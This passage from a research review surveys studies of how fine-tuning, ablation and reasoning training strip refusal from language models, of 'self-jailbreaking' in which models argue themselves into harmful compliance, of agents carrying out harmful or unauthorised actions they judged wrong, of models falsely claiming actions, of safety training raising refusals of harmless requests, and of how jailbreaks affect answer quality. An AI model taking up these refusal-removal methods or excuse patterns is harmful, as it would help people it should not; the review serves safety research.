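The drift grew throughout training in all three tested models. Safety often fell in two phases. In Qwen3-8B, trained on Dolly, the drift rose from 0 to 6 while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1. This pattern looks like a model leaving a safety basin, although Llama 3.1 8B's safety declined more evenly on one of the two datasets.

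The late collapse fits the t⁴ law, but the drift leading up to it doesn't obviously fit. Springer and colleagues predict movement that starts slowly and speeds up, whereas this drift was fastest at the start. The two papers measure movement along different directions, so both could be right.

The same study scored harmless examples by how strongly each one pushed the weights in a harmful direction and away from a safe one. It then fine-tuned models on groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest. For Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly, attack success was 80% after training on the riskiest group and 5% after the safest. Earlier rankings often put the groups in the wrong order. The weight-based ranking by He and colleagues ordered them correctly in only one of six cases, and for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, attack success was 3% after its "riskiest" group and 16% after its "safest". However, their method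 was designed to find a small extreme set, which is easier than ordering a whole dataset.

Two other papers suggest that training data weakens refusal when it pushes a model towards compliance. *DataShield* (2026) scored examples by how far they shift a model's activations towards compliance, and found that models trained on the lowest-scoring examples stayed at least as safe as before. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that harmless data does most damage when it trains a model to answer requests it would otherwise have refused.

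### Refusal that is overridden

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest effects from harmless data. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 6% to 75% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7% to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training beforehand lowered the starting rates to zero, but the same 100 examples still raised them to between 60% and 86%.

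They also tested whether examples whose gradients conflict with safety cause the damage. Training Llama on the 100 examples with the least conflict still produced attack success of 53% or 67%, depending on how they measured conflict, compared with 76% for random examples. Conflict makes the damage worse, but filtering out the conflicting examples would not prevent it. This is expected if the task gradient turns towards refusal's weights later in training.

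The paper describes the loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. After training on 100 examples, Llama's MMLU score fell from 69% to 55%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of its margin over chance. After 5,000 examples it scored 28%. Training this destructive probably damages much besides refusal. With low-rank fine-tuning, the same 100 examples left Llama's MMLU score almost unchanged and attacks succeeded 2% of the time, although 5,000 examples raised that rate to 45%. The collapse after 100 examples therefore depended as much on the training method as on the data.

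Refusal seems to survive this training in some form, but something stronger overrides it. Guo and colleagues decoded Llama's activations at each layer as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of refusal words and compliance words at the start of the reply. After the harmless training, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

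The evidence that the final layer causes the switch is weaker than it looks. Copying the safe model's final-layer activation into the damaged model recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But the first word of the reply depends almost entirely on that activation, so copying it would restore the preference no matter where in the network the damage occurred.

The speed of recovery is better evidence that the knowledge survives. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after the 100-example training, and starting the reply with a refusal phrase cut it from 60% to 2% in one version of Llama. These fixes help a developer who notices the problem, but they don't stop someone who wants the refusals gone. Tamper-resistant training tries to address that case.

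### Three deliberate ways to remove refusal

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of deliberately removing refusal from the same two models that Guo and colleagues used. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate harmful answers that someone else has written. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the harmful ones. Ablation edits the refusal direction out of the weights without any training.

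All three brought the models close to the maximum harmfulness score of 5 on two standard sets of harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, but they affected other abilities very differently. The table's columns cover multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge), school maths problems (GSM8K), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and following precise instructions (IFEval). All figures are percentages.

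| Model | Intervention | ARC-Challenge | Maths | Coding | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.5 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 |
| | Supervised training | 37.6 | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 |
| | Ablation | 45.2 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 51.8 | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 |
| | Supervised training | 32.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
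| | Reinforcement learning | 48.6 | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 |
| | Ablation | 52.2 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 |

Supervised training did by far the most damage, especially to Llama. Its ARC-Challenge score of 32.5 was not far above the 25 or so expected from guessing, and it no longer produced any working programs. Some of the damage may be a failure to produce usable answers rather than a loss of knowledge. The maths and coding tests require the model to write a solution, while ARC-Challenge, the science test, only compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options.

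Reinforcement learning and ablation left these scores almost unchanged. The small gains are probably not real improvements in ability. Qwen also gained six points on a test of everyday common sense after reinforcement learning, and it is hard to see how training on harmful requests would have helped with that. Reinforcement learning also lowered Llama's score from 55 to 45 on a test of truthfulness and from 64 to 49 on a test of social bias. Ablation lowered the same two scores by about four and two points.

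Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that the comparison between the two kinds of training isn't entirely fair. Reinforcement learning quickly reached near-maximum harmfulness. Supervised training took longer to get close, and stopping it earlier would have produced a less harmful but less damaged model. The training settings also differed, and there were no repeat runs with other random seeds. A gentler form of supervised training might have damaged Llama's maths ability much less.

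The three Llama models weren't equally harmful on every test, either. On another set of harmful requests, Llama complied with 46% after supervised training, 78% after ablation and 81% after reinforcement learning. Valid harmful answers made up 31%, 60% and 66% of all responses, respectively. The three methods differed much less for Qwen, which gave valid answers to between 54% and 56% of requests.

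Reinforcement learning also made the models agree to things they couldn't do. They claimed to have carried out actions they had no tools for, and they invented facts about things that don't exist. On a test of such inventions, the rate of false acceptance rose from 16% to 97% for Llama and from 61% to 99% for Qwen. The paper treats this as a side effect of reinforcement learning specifically, but the rates were about as high after supervised training (98% and 97%), although those answers were often confused. A little further training to admit such limits lowered the rate to 2% for Llama and 79% for Qwen, and left both models about as willing to answer harmful requests as before.

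The harmful behaviour spread well beyond the training data. Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning to train models on one category of harm, such as deception, and these models scored about 4.6 out of 5 on average across 16 categories. Training on privacy violations was the main exception.

### Recognising harm after refusal is gone

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still recognise them. Kabir and Tiganj asked each model to rate harmful requests instead of answering them. The model rated how clearly each request broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance a helpful answer would contain.

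After reinforcement learning, both models gave nearly the same ratings as the originals, yet they fulfilled requests that they rated as dangerous. Ablation left Llama's ratings almost intact and lowered Qwen's somewhat. After supervised training, the ratings collapsed in both models. This could mean that the models could no longer identify harmful requests, but they had also lost most of their ability to follow instructions, which the rating task requires.

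The models could judge a request correctly but were not good at judging their own behavior. In sample answers, the altered Qwen models generally said they were very likely to refuse harmful requests.

The internal measurements show a similar ordering. The researchers compared the patterns of activations that the same prompts produced in each altered model and its original, layer by layer. Models trained by reinforcement learning stayed closest to the original and differed mainly in the late layers, where other studies have also found that refusal emerges. Supervised training changed the patterns most, at every depth. After ablation, Llama's activations began to differ from the original's at a much earlier layer than Qwen's.

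They then tried to repair the models by restoring each activation's component along the original refusal direction r̂:

x' = x + λ (r̂·x_original − r̂·x) r̂

Here x_original is the unaltered model's activation for the same prompt, and λ sets the strength of the repair. In the earlier two-number example, ablation removed a component of 7 and turned (5, 5) into (0.8, −0.6). A repair with λ = 1 adds back 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and restores (5, 5).

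The repair restored much of the refusal after ablation, some after reinforcement learning, and essentially none after supervised training. Success after ablation was almost guaranteed, because the repair puts back what ablation removed. The difference between the two kinds of training is more informative, because it suggests that reinforcement learning left part of the original refusal mechanism in place, while supervised training spread its changes over much more than one direction. The method is useful for diagnosis but isn't a practical fix, because it needs the original model's activations for every prompt.

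### The safety-reflection test

If a model still recognises harm, instructing it to consider harm before answering might restore refusal. Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse it and whether an answer would enable harm. They scored the responses for harmfulness on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Training | Without reflection | With reflection | Fall |
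|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The paper concludes that reflection strongly suppresses harmful answers after reinforcement learning but barely does so after supervised training, because supervised models have lost their awareness of harm. The Qwen results support this very well. The Llama results contradict it, since the supervised model's score fell slightly more than the reinforcement-learning model's and ended slightly lower. Reflection also suppressed harmful answers in ablated models, moderately in Qwen and more strongly in Llama.

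In Llama, the ability to rate harm correctly doesn't predict the response to reflection. The model trained by reinforcement learning had kept that ability but was still fairly harmful after the reminder, while the supervised model had apparently lost it and improved just as much. One possible reason is that the supervised model was badly damaged, and the longer, more complicated prompt may have led it to write confused text that the judge scored as harmless. Counting refusals and incoherent replies separately would show whether the reminder made this model safer or only less able to answer.

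## Self-jailbreaking in reasoning models

Kabir and Tiganj made some altered models refuse again just by telling them to consider harm before answering. Many open-weight reasoning models catch harmful requests less reliably than other chat models do, even though they already write at length before they answer. Their chains of thought often state that a request is harmful and then give a reason to answer it anyway.

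### An excuse the user never gave

Yong and Bach (2025) define self-jailbreaking as when a reasoning model reasons its way past its safety tuning in its chain of thought and assists with a harmful request, even though the user has not tried to jailbreak or deceive it. They presented their paper, *Self-Jailbreaking*, at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

In the bakery example, a customer asks only for the secret sourdough recipe. In its chain of thought, the model restates the request, notes that the recipe is confidential, and supposes that the customer may be a new baker in training, although nobody has said so. It then treats the recipe as staff material and gives the quantities in its reply. The model makes up the story about the new baker, which the customer would have to do in an ordinary persuasive jailbreak.

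In the published cases, the model recognises that a request is harmful, then finds an excuse to comply. In one, the user asked for a plan to steal card details from a shop's customers. The model's reasoning called this a serious crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and the model gave a plan. Yong and Bach sorted 100 such chains of thought from five models into six kinds of excuse: a benign intent, a hypothetical situation, an educational purpose, a fictional setting, a possible benefit of helping, and a possible legal exception. The proportions of each kind differed between models. The kinds also overlap, since a student's research project is both educational and benign.

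It is unclear where the models learned to make these excuses, but they probably picked up this style of argument in pretraining. One of the model families, s1.1, learned to reason from only 1,000 science and puzzle examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user", in that data.

### How often it happens

Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, built on chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. Developers had trained them to reason about maths, science or code, some by imitation, some by reinforcement learning and one by both. The researchers sent each model the 313 StrongREJECT requests in their plain wording. GPT-5 rated the final answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe) without considering the chain of thought.

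Attack success rates rose from below 5% in the original chat models to between 60% and 95% after reasoning training. GPT-5 also searched the chains of thought for self-jailbreaking sentences and found them in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. This detection seems reliable. On 250 chains of thought that Yong and Bach labelled by hand, GPT-5 flagged 93.0% of those that contained self-jailbreaking, and 93.9% of those it flagged did contain it.

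The reported rates depend partly on a lenient scoring threshold. Yong and Bach counted any score above 1 as a success, and a 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. A stricter threshold would lower the rates, though perhaps not by much for s1.1-7B, the model they studied most closely. In the self-jailbreaking cases they examined, about 90% of its answers scored 3, which means an accurate outline with gaps. They also limited the reasoning to 500 tokens, which is short for reasoning models. Longer reasoning might include more justifications for complying, or more reconsideration.

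It is also unclear whether the 20% to 60% is a share of successful attacks or of all answers. The results describe it as a share of successes, but the paper defines its self-jailbreaking rate as a share of all answers. In a model with an attack success rate of 80%, self-jailbreaking in 40% of all answers would mean it occurred in half of the successes.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning training can damage safety. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, they compared reasoning models with the chat models that developers had built them from. On a set of adversarial requests, the average safety score fell from 80% to 20% in models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. The paper's overview chart shows similar drops in five other areas, but the results for different areas come from different training methods, so no single method caused all the drops.

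Reasoning training can increase refusals as well as reduce them. Kini and colleagues also found that models trained on written reasoning examples refused 83% of simple moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the original chat models.

### The models can still recognise harm

Yong and Bach asked reasoning models directly whether the StrongREJECT requests were safe, and the models called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. But every StrongREJECT request is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%.

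*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) provides a better test because its measure also penalises false alarms. The measure is the probability that a model rates a random harmful request as more harmful than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Seven reasoning models from the R1 and s1 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and six ordinary chat models all scored close to 1, but only the reasoning models then gave highly harmful answers.

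Yong and Bach also report that in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. This figure is less informative than it seems because the instructions for GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as occurring when the model clearly understands the harm. GPT-5 should therefore have excluded most cases without such a statement.

A rival explanation comes from In and colleagues. Developers mostly teach reasoning with maths and code, where a good chain of thought restates the problem and then solves it, without first deciding whether to solve it at all. When the researchers instructed models to analyse the user's intent first, the models still gave harmful answers at a substantial rate. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter model was asked for a sexist email. It wrote that such an email would be unethical and illegal, then went ahead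 because the user had requested it. Unlike the model in the bakery case, it invented no excuse, but both chains of thought end by solving the problem.

### The causal test

Yong and Bach think that reasoning training makes a model more compliant in general, and that self-jailbreaking then lowers the model's internal estimate of how harmful a request is. To test this in s1.1-7B, they took a direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model that s1.1-7B was built on.

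For the compliance direction, they gave the Qwen model opposing system prompts, so that it assisted in some responses and refused in others, and compared its average activations. For perceived harmfulness, the system prompts made it classify requests as unsafe or as safe. The two directions had a cosine of only about 0.1, in line with the evidence that models encode harm and refusal separately. The score for either direction at layer l is

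score = (h · v) / ‖V‖

Here h is the activation at the end of a sentence, v is the direction at that layer, and ‖V‖ is the length of the vector made by joining the directions from all the layers. Dividing by the same length at every layer keeps the scores comparable across layers. The scores have no natural unit, so a change of 3 means little by itself.

Even before it wrote any reasoning, s1.1-7B scored much higher on compliance than the Qwen model it was trained from, mainly in the later layers. To test what self-jailbreaking sentences add to this, Yong and Bach used 102 cases they had labelled by hand. Whenever GPT-5 flagged a sentence as self-jailbreaking, they stopped the model and had it regenerate that sentence until GPT-5 no longer flagged it. The earlier text stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the sentence itself.

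| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated | −0.2 | +0.1 |

All six kinds of excuse raised compliance and lowered perceived harmfulness. Assuming benign intent lowered perceived harmfulness most (−4.1), and speculating about legal exceptions lowered it least (−1.9). Hypothetical situations raised compliance most (+4.4).

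The comparison is well controlled, but it measures the model's activations and not its answers. The activations at the end of a sentence partly reflect its content, so a sentence suggesting that a request is for a story would probably lower the perceived-harm score even if it didn't affect what the model did next. Counting how many of the 102 rewritten chains of thought ended in refusal would test more directly whether the excuses cause compliance.

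The perceived-harm score also depends on how the researchers calculate it. Before s1.1-7B started reasoning, its scores made the StrongREJECT requests appear safe when the researchers derived the direction from the Qwen model's responses, but highly unsafe when they derived it from the prompts. They traced one chain of thought with both versions, and perceived harmfulness fell at the self-jailbreaking sentences in each, so changes in the score seem more trustworthy than its absolute level.

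### Raising perceived harmfulness

Yong and Bach next tested whether changing the activations would change the model's answers. Starting right after a self-jailbreaking sentence, they steered the activations towards higher perceived harm. With stronger steering, s1.1-7B refused more often, even though that sentence remained in its chain of thought. Steering against the compliance direction also produced more refusals.

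In another version, they set the steering strength separately at each layer to oppose the measured fall in perceived harmfulness. For instance, if a layer's score was −0.8, they took 0.8 and scaled it down to 0.08 to keep the text fluent. In their published example, the model had been about to help with a website promoting hate. After steering, its reasoning raised the possibility that the user was planning something illegal, and it refused.

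A model can still refuse after writing an excuse if something raises its estimate of harm, but that doesn't prove the excuse caused the original compliance. Zhao and colleagues had already found that adding a harm direction makes chat models refuse even harmless requests, so such steering would probably produce refusals whatever had made the model comply. Applying the same steering to harmless requests would show how much of the effect is specific to self-jailbreaking.

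### Fifty safety examples

Yong and Bach tested a simple remedy. They added 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples used for s1.1-7B and repeated the training from the Qwen model. The 50 came from STAR-1, a public set of 1,000 examples in which a model recalls a usage policy in its chain of thought, explains how a request breaks it and refuses.

The attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. Accuracy did not drop on MATH-500 (competition maths problems) or GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The same recipe cut a Llama model's attack success rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

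The retrained models were less secure against users who did try to deceive them. Three simple jailbreaks succeeded 14% to 17% of the time on the two models, compared with 85% to 94% without the safety examples. On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that use thousands of jailbreak tactics, the success rates were 20% for the Qwen-based model and 25% for the Llama one. Training on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples barely helped, with a rate of 21% for a Llama model. Yong and Bach conclude that safety examples need to include adversarial prompts as well as plain harmful requests.

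About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking reasoning. In one, the model considered whether a user who asked for a computer virus might be curious or a student, but decided it was better to refuse. Yong and Bach found that the retrained model scored lower on compliance, and they think this is why such reasoning no longer led it to comply with harmful requests.

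Excuses appeared in 37% of one model's safe responses and in 20% to 60% of other models' harmful ones, so an excuse alone is a poor predictor of whether a response will be harmful. This complicates the claim that excuses cause harmful answers. Counting excuses in the original reasoning models' refusals would give a fairer comparison.

Yong and Bach tested the retrained models on reasoning problems and harmful requests, but not on harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested one of the nine models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version of R1, on such requests. After full STAR-1 training, its refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 36.4%. Mixing fifty examples into other training may increase these refusals less than adding a thousand afterwards, but this needs testing.

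### A broader definition

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same name for a broader behaviour in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, published in the Findings of the ACL in 2026. In their definition, a model first recognises that a request is harmful and then overrides that judgment later in its reasoning. They don't require the user to be honest, and they measured the behaviour with 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. Many of their cases would not count as self-jailbreaking for Yong and Bach, because the prompt itself was a jailbreak.

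The researchers divided the chain of thought into three stages: risk awareness, where the model notices a danger or fails to; risk analysis, where it assesses the danger; and response strategy, where it decides how to answer. One judge model checked the first stage for awareness, and another checked the final answer for harmful content. They classed a case as harm misidentification if the answer was harmful and the reasoning had shown no awareness of the danger.

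Harm misidentification was rare. Self-jailbreaking accounted for nearly 80% of the harmful answers in Mao and colleagues' main analysis and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model in the study. Yong and Bach found only 20% to 60%, but they required a sentence that argues for compliance, whereas Mao and colleagues seem to have counted almost any harmful answer that followed an awareness of risk.

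Their breakdown of the cases supports this reading. In each of the five models whose cases they sorted, more than 55% were what they call "warning" cases, in which the model decides that a disclaimer makes it acceptable to answer. In another 37% to 41%, the model reinterpreted the request as benign, which is close to what Yong and Bach describe. The remaining 2% to 5% involved faulty logic, often after the prompt had imposed contradictory conditions. Without the warning cases, the two studies disagree much less.

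Two human experts agreed fairly well with the judge model on which cases were self-jailbreaking (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85). Risk analysis was harder to distinguish from response strategy, but that doesn't affect the main percentages.

### Chain-of-Guardrail

If the model's opening judgment is usually right, it makes sense to leave it alone and repair the reasoning that follows. Mao and colleagues' training method, Chain-of-Guardrail, does this in two alternative ways. The model first writes a chain of thought for a harmful request, and a classifier identifies the type of self-jailbreaking, if any.

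*Safety Recomposition* keeps the risk-awareness stage and has the model rewrite the other two stages so they lead to a safe answer. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the whole corrected text.

*Safety Backtrack* keeps all of the original reasoning, including its mistakes, and adds a passage at the end that checks the faulty steps. Training on the whole text would teach the model to make the mistakes as well as to correct them, so the loss leaves the original reasoning out:

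loss = −(sum of log p(token | request and all earlier tokens), over the self-check and the answer only)

Suppose the original reasoning has 300 tokens, the self-check 60 and the answer 100. The model reads all 460, but only the last 160 count towards the loss. In an experiment on Qwen3-8B, including the original reasoning in the loss raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.0% to 22.4%, and that of an automated attack that rewrites prompts from 26.8% to 59.8%.

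The main comparison used three Qwen3 models and several earlier methods, including SafeKey, which trains a model to write a key sentence about safety in its reasoning. The table gives averages, in per cent, over five safety tests and over four tests of maths, science and coding.

| Training | Attack success, 8B | Reasoning, 8B | Attack success, 32B | Reasoning, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 81.3 | 39.8 | 85.8 |
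| STAR-1 | 16.2 | 79.6 | 14.9 | 77.0 |
| SafeKey | 9.4 | 73.5 | 9.6 | 75.0 |
| Safety Backtrack | 11.5 | 80.8 | 9.9 | 83.6 |
| Safety Recomposition | 11.5 | 79.9 | 6.1 | 84.9 |

Chain-of-Guardrail cuts attack success about as much as SafeKey does but reduces reasoning ability far less. It lowered the 32B model's GPQA-Diamond accuracy by about three points, from 65.7% to 62.4%, while SafeKey lowered it to 54.3%. The rise from 54.3% to 62.4% described in the paper's introduction is relative to SafeKey, not the untreated model.

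The comparison may favour the new method because it started from 15,000 harmful requests, while STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples. The main tests also leave out harmless requests that sound dangerous, as does the work by Yong and Bach. Training only on harmful requests could easily make a model too cautious, and tests of maths and coding wouldn't reveal this.

Training on STAR-1 lowered the 32B model's reasoning score by almost nine points, whereas Yong and Bach saw no loss in a 7B model. They used only 50 examples from the same data and mixed them in with the reasoning training. Either the small number of examples or the mixing could explain why they saw no loss. Mao and colleagues noticed that models trained on STAR-1 wrote much shorter chains of thought for hard problems, which may be one reason for their lower scores.

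A third remedy, proposed by In and colleagues, follows from the structural explanation. It trains a model on 1,000 examples in which the chain of thought restates the request, judges in a sentence whether it is harmful, and then either refuses at once or solves the problem. An earlier version without the restatement weakened the model's reasoning ability. The researchers think this is because the examples no longer resembled the reasoning the model had originally learned.

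### Whether the reasoning decides the answer

All these remedies assume that the chain of thought affects whether the model complies. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that it often has little effect. They tested four open-weight reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on about 2,500 harmful and 2,900 harmless requests.

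They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its accuracy was 76% to 88%, with refusals and compliant answers weighted equally. The token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activations. This fits Yong and Bach's finding that s1.1-7B scored high on compliance before it had written anything.

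A predictable outcome isn't necessarily a settled one, since some requests are simply easier to judge. To check, Ri and colleagues cut chains of thought short at various points and generated eight final answers from each. If a share q of the answers were refusals, the variation was

variation = 4q(1 − q)

The score is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of the eight answers that are refusals. It is 1 when half are refusals, about 0.44 when one is, and 0 when all eight agree. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning.

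Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought contained at least one change of stance, where the text goes from favouring refusal to favouring compliance or the reverse. This is relevant to self-jailbreaking because an excuse that follows a statement of harm is such a change. The researchers generated 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after it, and 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. Most came when the model was already almost certain to give one type of answer.

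A minority of changes did affect the answer, and 87% to 98% of those pushed it in the direction the text suggested. Switching reasoning on also made three of the four models more likely to comply, as expected from self-jailbreaking, but it made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. The usual answer changed for at most 30% of requests. This evidence suggests that some excuses do change the model's answer, but many more accompany an answer it would have given anyway. The study didn't include s1.1-7B, where excuses may have more influence.

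The same paper raises doubts about safety-reasoning data. Full STAR-1 training cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 87% to 41%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 46%. It had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, raising harmful compliance from 27% to 72% and cutting mistaken refusals from 45% to 15%. Neither model clearly became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B was already cautious, and training on another model's reasoning may have overwritten some of that caution.

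Many harmful chains of thought contain no argument near the point where they turn harmful. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,018 harmful chains of thought from four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and had a language model label each of the 56,931 sentences by its function. In 70% of the chains that went on to work out the harmful task, the five sentences before the first harmful one contained neither a safety concern nor an excuse.

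This seems to contradict the figures of 80% and 94% from Mao and colleagues, but the two studies may classify the same response differently. If a model mentions a risk in its opening lines and starts on the harmful content ten sentences later, that would count as self-jailbreaking in one study and as a direct transition in the other. The prompts and models also differed. Still, if most models move from a remark about risk into the task without arguing for it, the structural explanation describes them better than the idea of a model persuading itself to comply.

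More generally, a chain of thought may not accurately explain how a model reached its answer. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, cites an experiment in which models mentioned a hint in their reasoning in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used it. Similarly, a model's reasoning can include an excuse that had no influence on its answer.

### Larger models and agents

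Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. The causal test and the steering both used s1.1-7B, and the 2026 studies examine related claims but do not repeat either experiment on a larger model. DeepSeek-R1 is the main larger model in the evidence, but Mao and colleagues only observed its behaviour.

Research on agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, has found a similar gap between judgment and action. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents harmful tasks and closely matched harmless ones. Separately, it showed the same models the pages from each task and asked whether they should stop. With reasoning switched on, the models said to stop on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. When they acted on those pages, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms. In 81% to 89% of those cases, they had said to stop when asked.

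Reasoning helped the models judge the tasks in *SEAM*. Without it, they said to stop on 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks and 38% to 44% of the harmless ones. But the models gave these judgments in answer to a separate question, so the result doesn't show that the agents recognised the harm while acting and then argued themselves out of it. Some agents did flag a safety issue in their reasoning and confirm the action anyway. Asking for a judgment before the action reduced harmful actions by about 12 percentage points with reasoning and 5 without.

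*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) provides the closest evidence from a leading model. It examines a July 2026 security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took harmful, unauthorised actions. The investigators read the full reasoning of Mythos 5 and several other models in runs where the models attacked. Between 11% and 57% of these runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. That reasoning often included a statement that the targets or environment were simulated, which resembles the hypothetical situations that Yong and Bach found in much smaller models. However, a model under test can have good reason to suspect a simulation, while nothing in a plain StrongREJECT request suggests a fictional setting. Every model also attacked in many runs without considering real-world harm at all, which self-jailbreaking can't explain.

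## How much ability survives when refusal is lost

A model that stops refusing may still give bad answers. In the bakery example, a jailbroken model might give the forbidden recipe with ten times too much salt. If jailbreaks usually spoiled answers like this, they would be less dangerous than attack success rates suggest. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that some jailbreaks do make answers worse, but that the strongest models lose little ability when they answer ordinary questions under a jailbreak.

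### Testing ability without harmful answers

It is hard to measure how much ability a jailbroken model has kept by grading its answers to dangerous requests. Few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and a judge model may not be able to either. A bad answer is also weak evidence that the jailbreak reduced the model's ability, since the model might never have been able to give a better one. A fair test compares the answer with one from the same model without any safety tuning, but developers rarely share such versions.

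In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of biology knowledge related to weapons. After measuring a model's normal accuracy, they made it refuse one of the two subjects, either with an instruction in the system prompt or by fine-tuning it on refusals. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the maths problems with the instruction and 95.5% after fine-tuning. Finally, they applied jailbreaks and marked the answers.

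This artificial refusal might differ from real refusal, so the researchers also tested the safety tuning that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had. They had another model rewrite maths problems to be about bombs, drugs or murder while keeping the numbers the same, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. Because an odd story could make a problem harder even if it is harmless, they also made a version of each problem about things like unicorns and magic potions, and used Claude's accuracy on those as the baseline.

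The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that the model loses:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right and gets 60% right under a jailbreak, the tax is (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%, although the fall is only 20 percentage points. A tax of zero means that the jailbreak cost nothing. Nikolić and colleagues calculated the jailbroken accuracy only over questions that the model answered, so a jailbreak that often fails can still have a low tax. (Their text also describes a successful jailbreak as one that gets a *correct* answer. Taken literally, that would make every successful jailbreak perfectly accurate, so the formula is the better guide to what they did.)

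### What eight jailbreaks cost in 2025

The loss of accuracy varied widely between methods. On Llama 3.1 70B, telling the model to ignore the ban on a subject did not reduce accuracy. Fine-tuning the refusals away reduced it only a little, as did filling the prompt with examples of an assistant that complies. An attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request reduced accuracy on school maths by up to 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. The largest loss reported in the study was 92%.

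Teaching the models to refuse had not damaged their abilities, since some jailbreaks recovered those abilities almost in full. The researchers also tested the altered models on unrelated subjects and found no significant change.

The wrong answers often looked serious. In one example, a worker's pay, measured in kilograms of cargo, goes up several times, and the task is to work out how much more the worker earns than a colleague after 20 shipments. The model solved the innocent version correctly (20 kilograms) but refused when the cargo was drugs. Under a jailbreak, it answered the drug version and explained its working in detail, but it divided the shipments wrongly between the pay rates and got 7. A judge that looks for detailed, confident text would probably have counted this as a complete success.

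Jailbreaks with similar success rates reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered more than 99% of the sinister maths problems under two of the attacks, but across the tests on that model, accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

I suspect that part of the 91% comes from errors in rewriting the requests rather than from lost ability. When a second model rewrites a request, it can drop or change a number, and then no solver could find the original answer. Nikolić and colleagues anticipated this and, in one version of the attack, told the rewriting model to change only the context and leave the question alone. That reduces the problem, but a model doesn't always follow such an instruction.

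The study also found that the tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the smaller 8B and 70B versions. Harder questions didn't clearly raise the tax either, from school maths through three levels of competition problems. However, a study of newer models a year later found that stronger models lose less ability.

### Stronger models lose less

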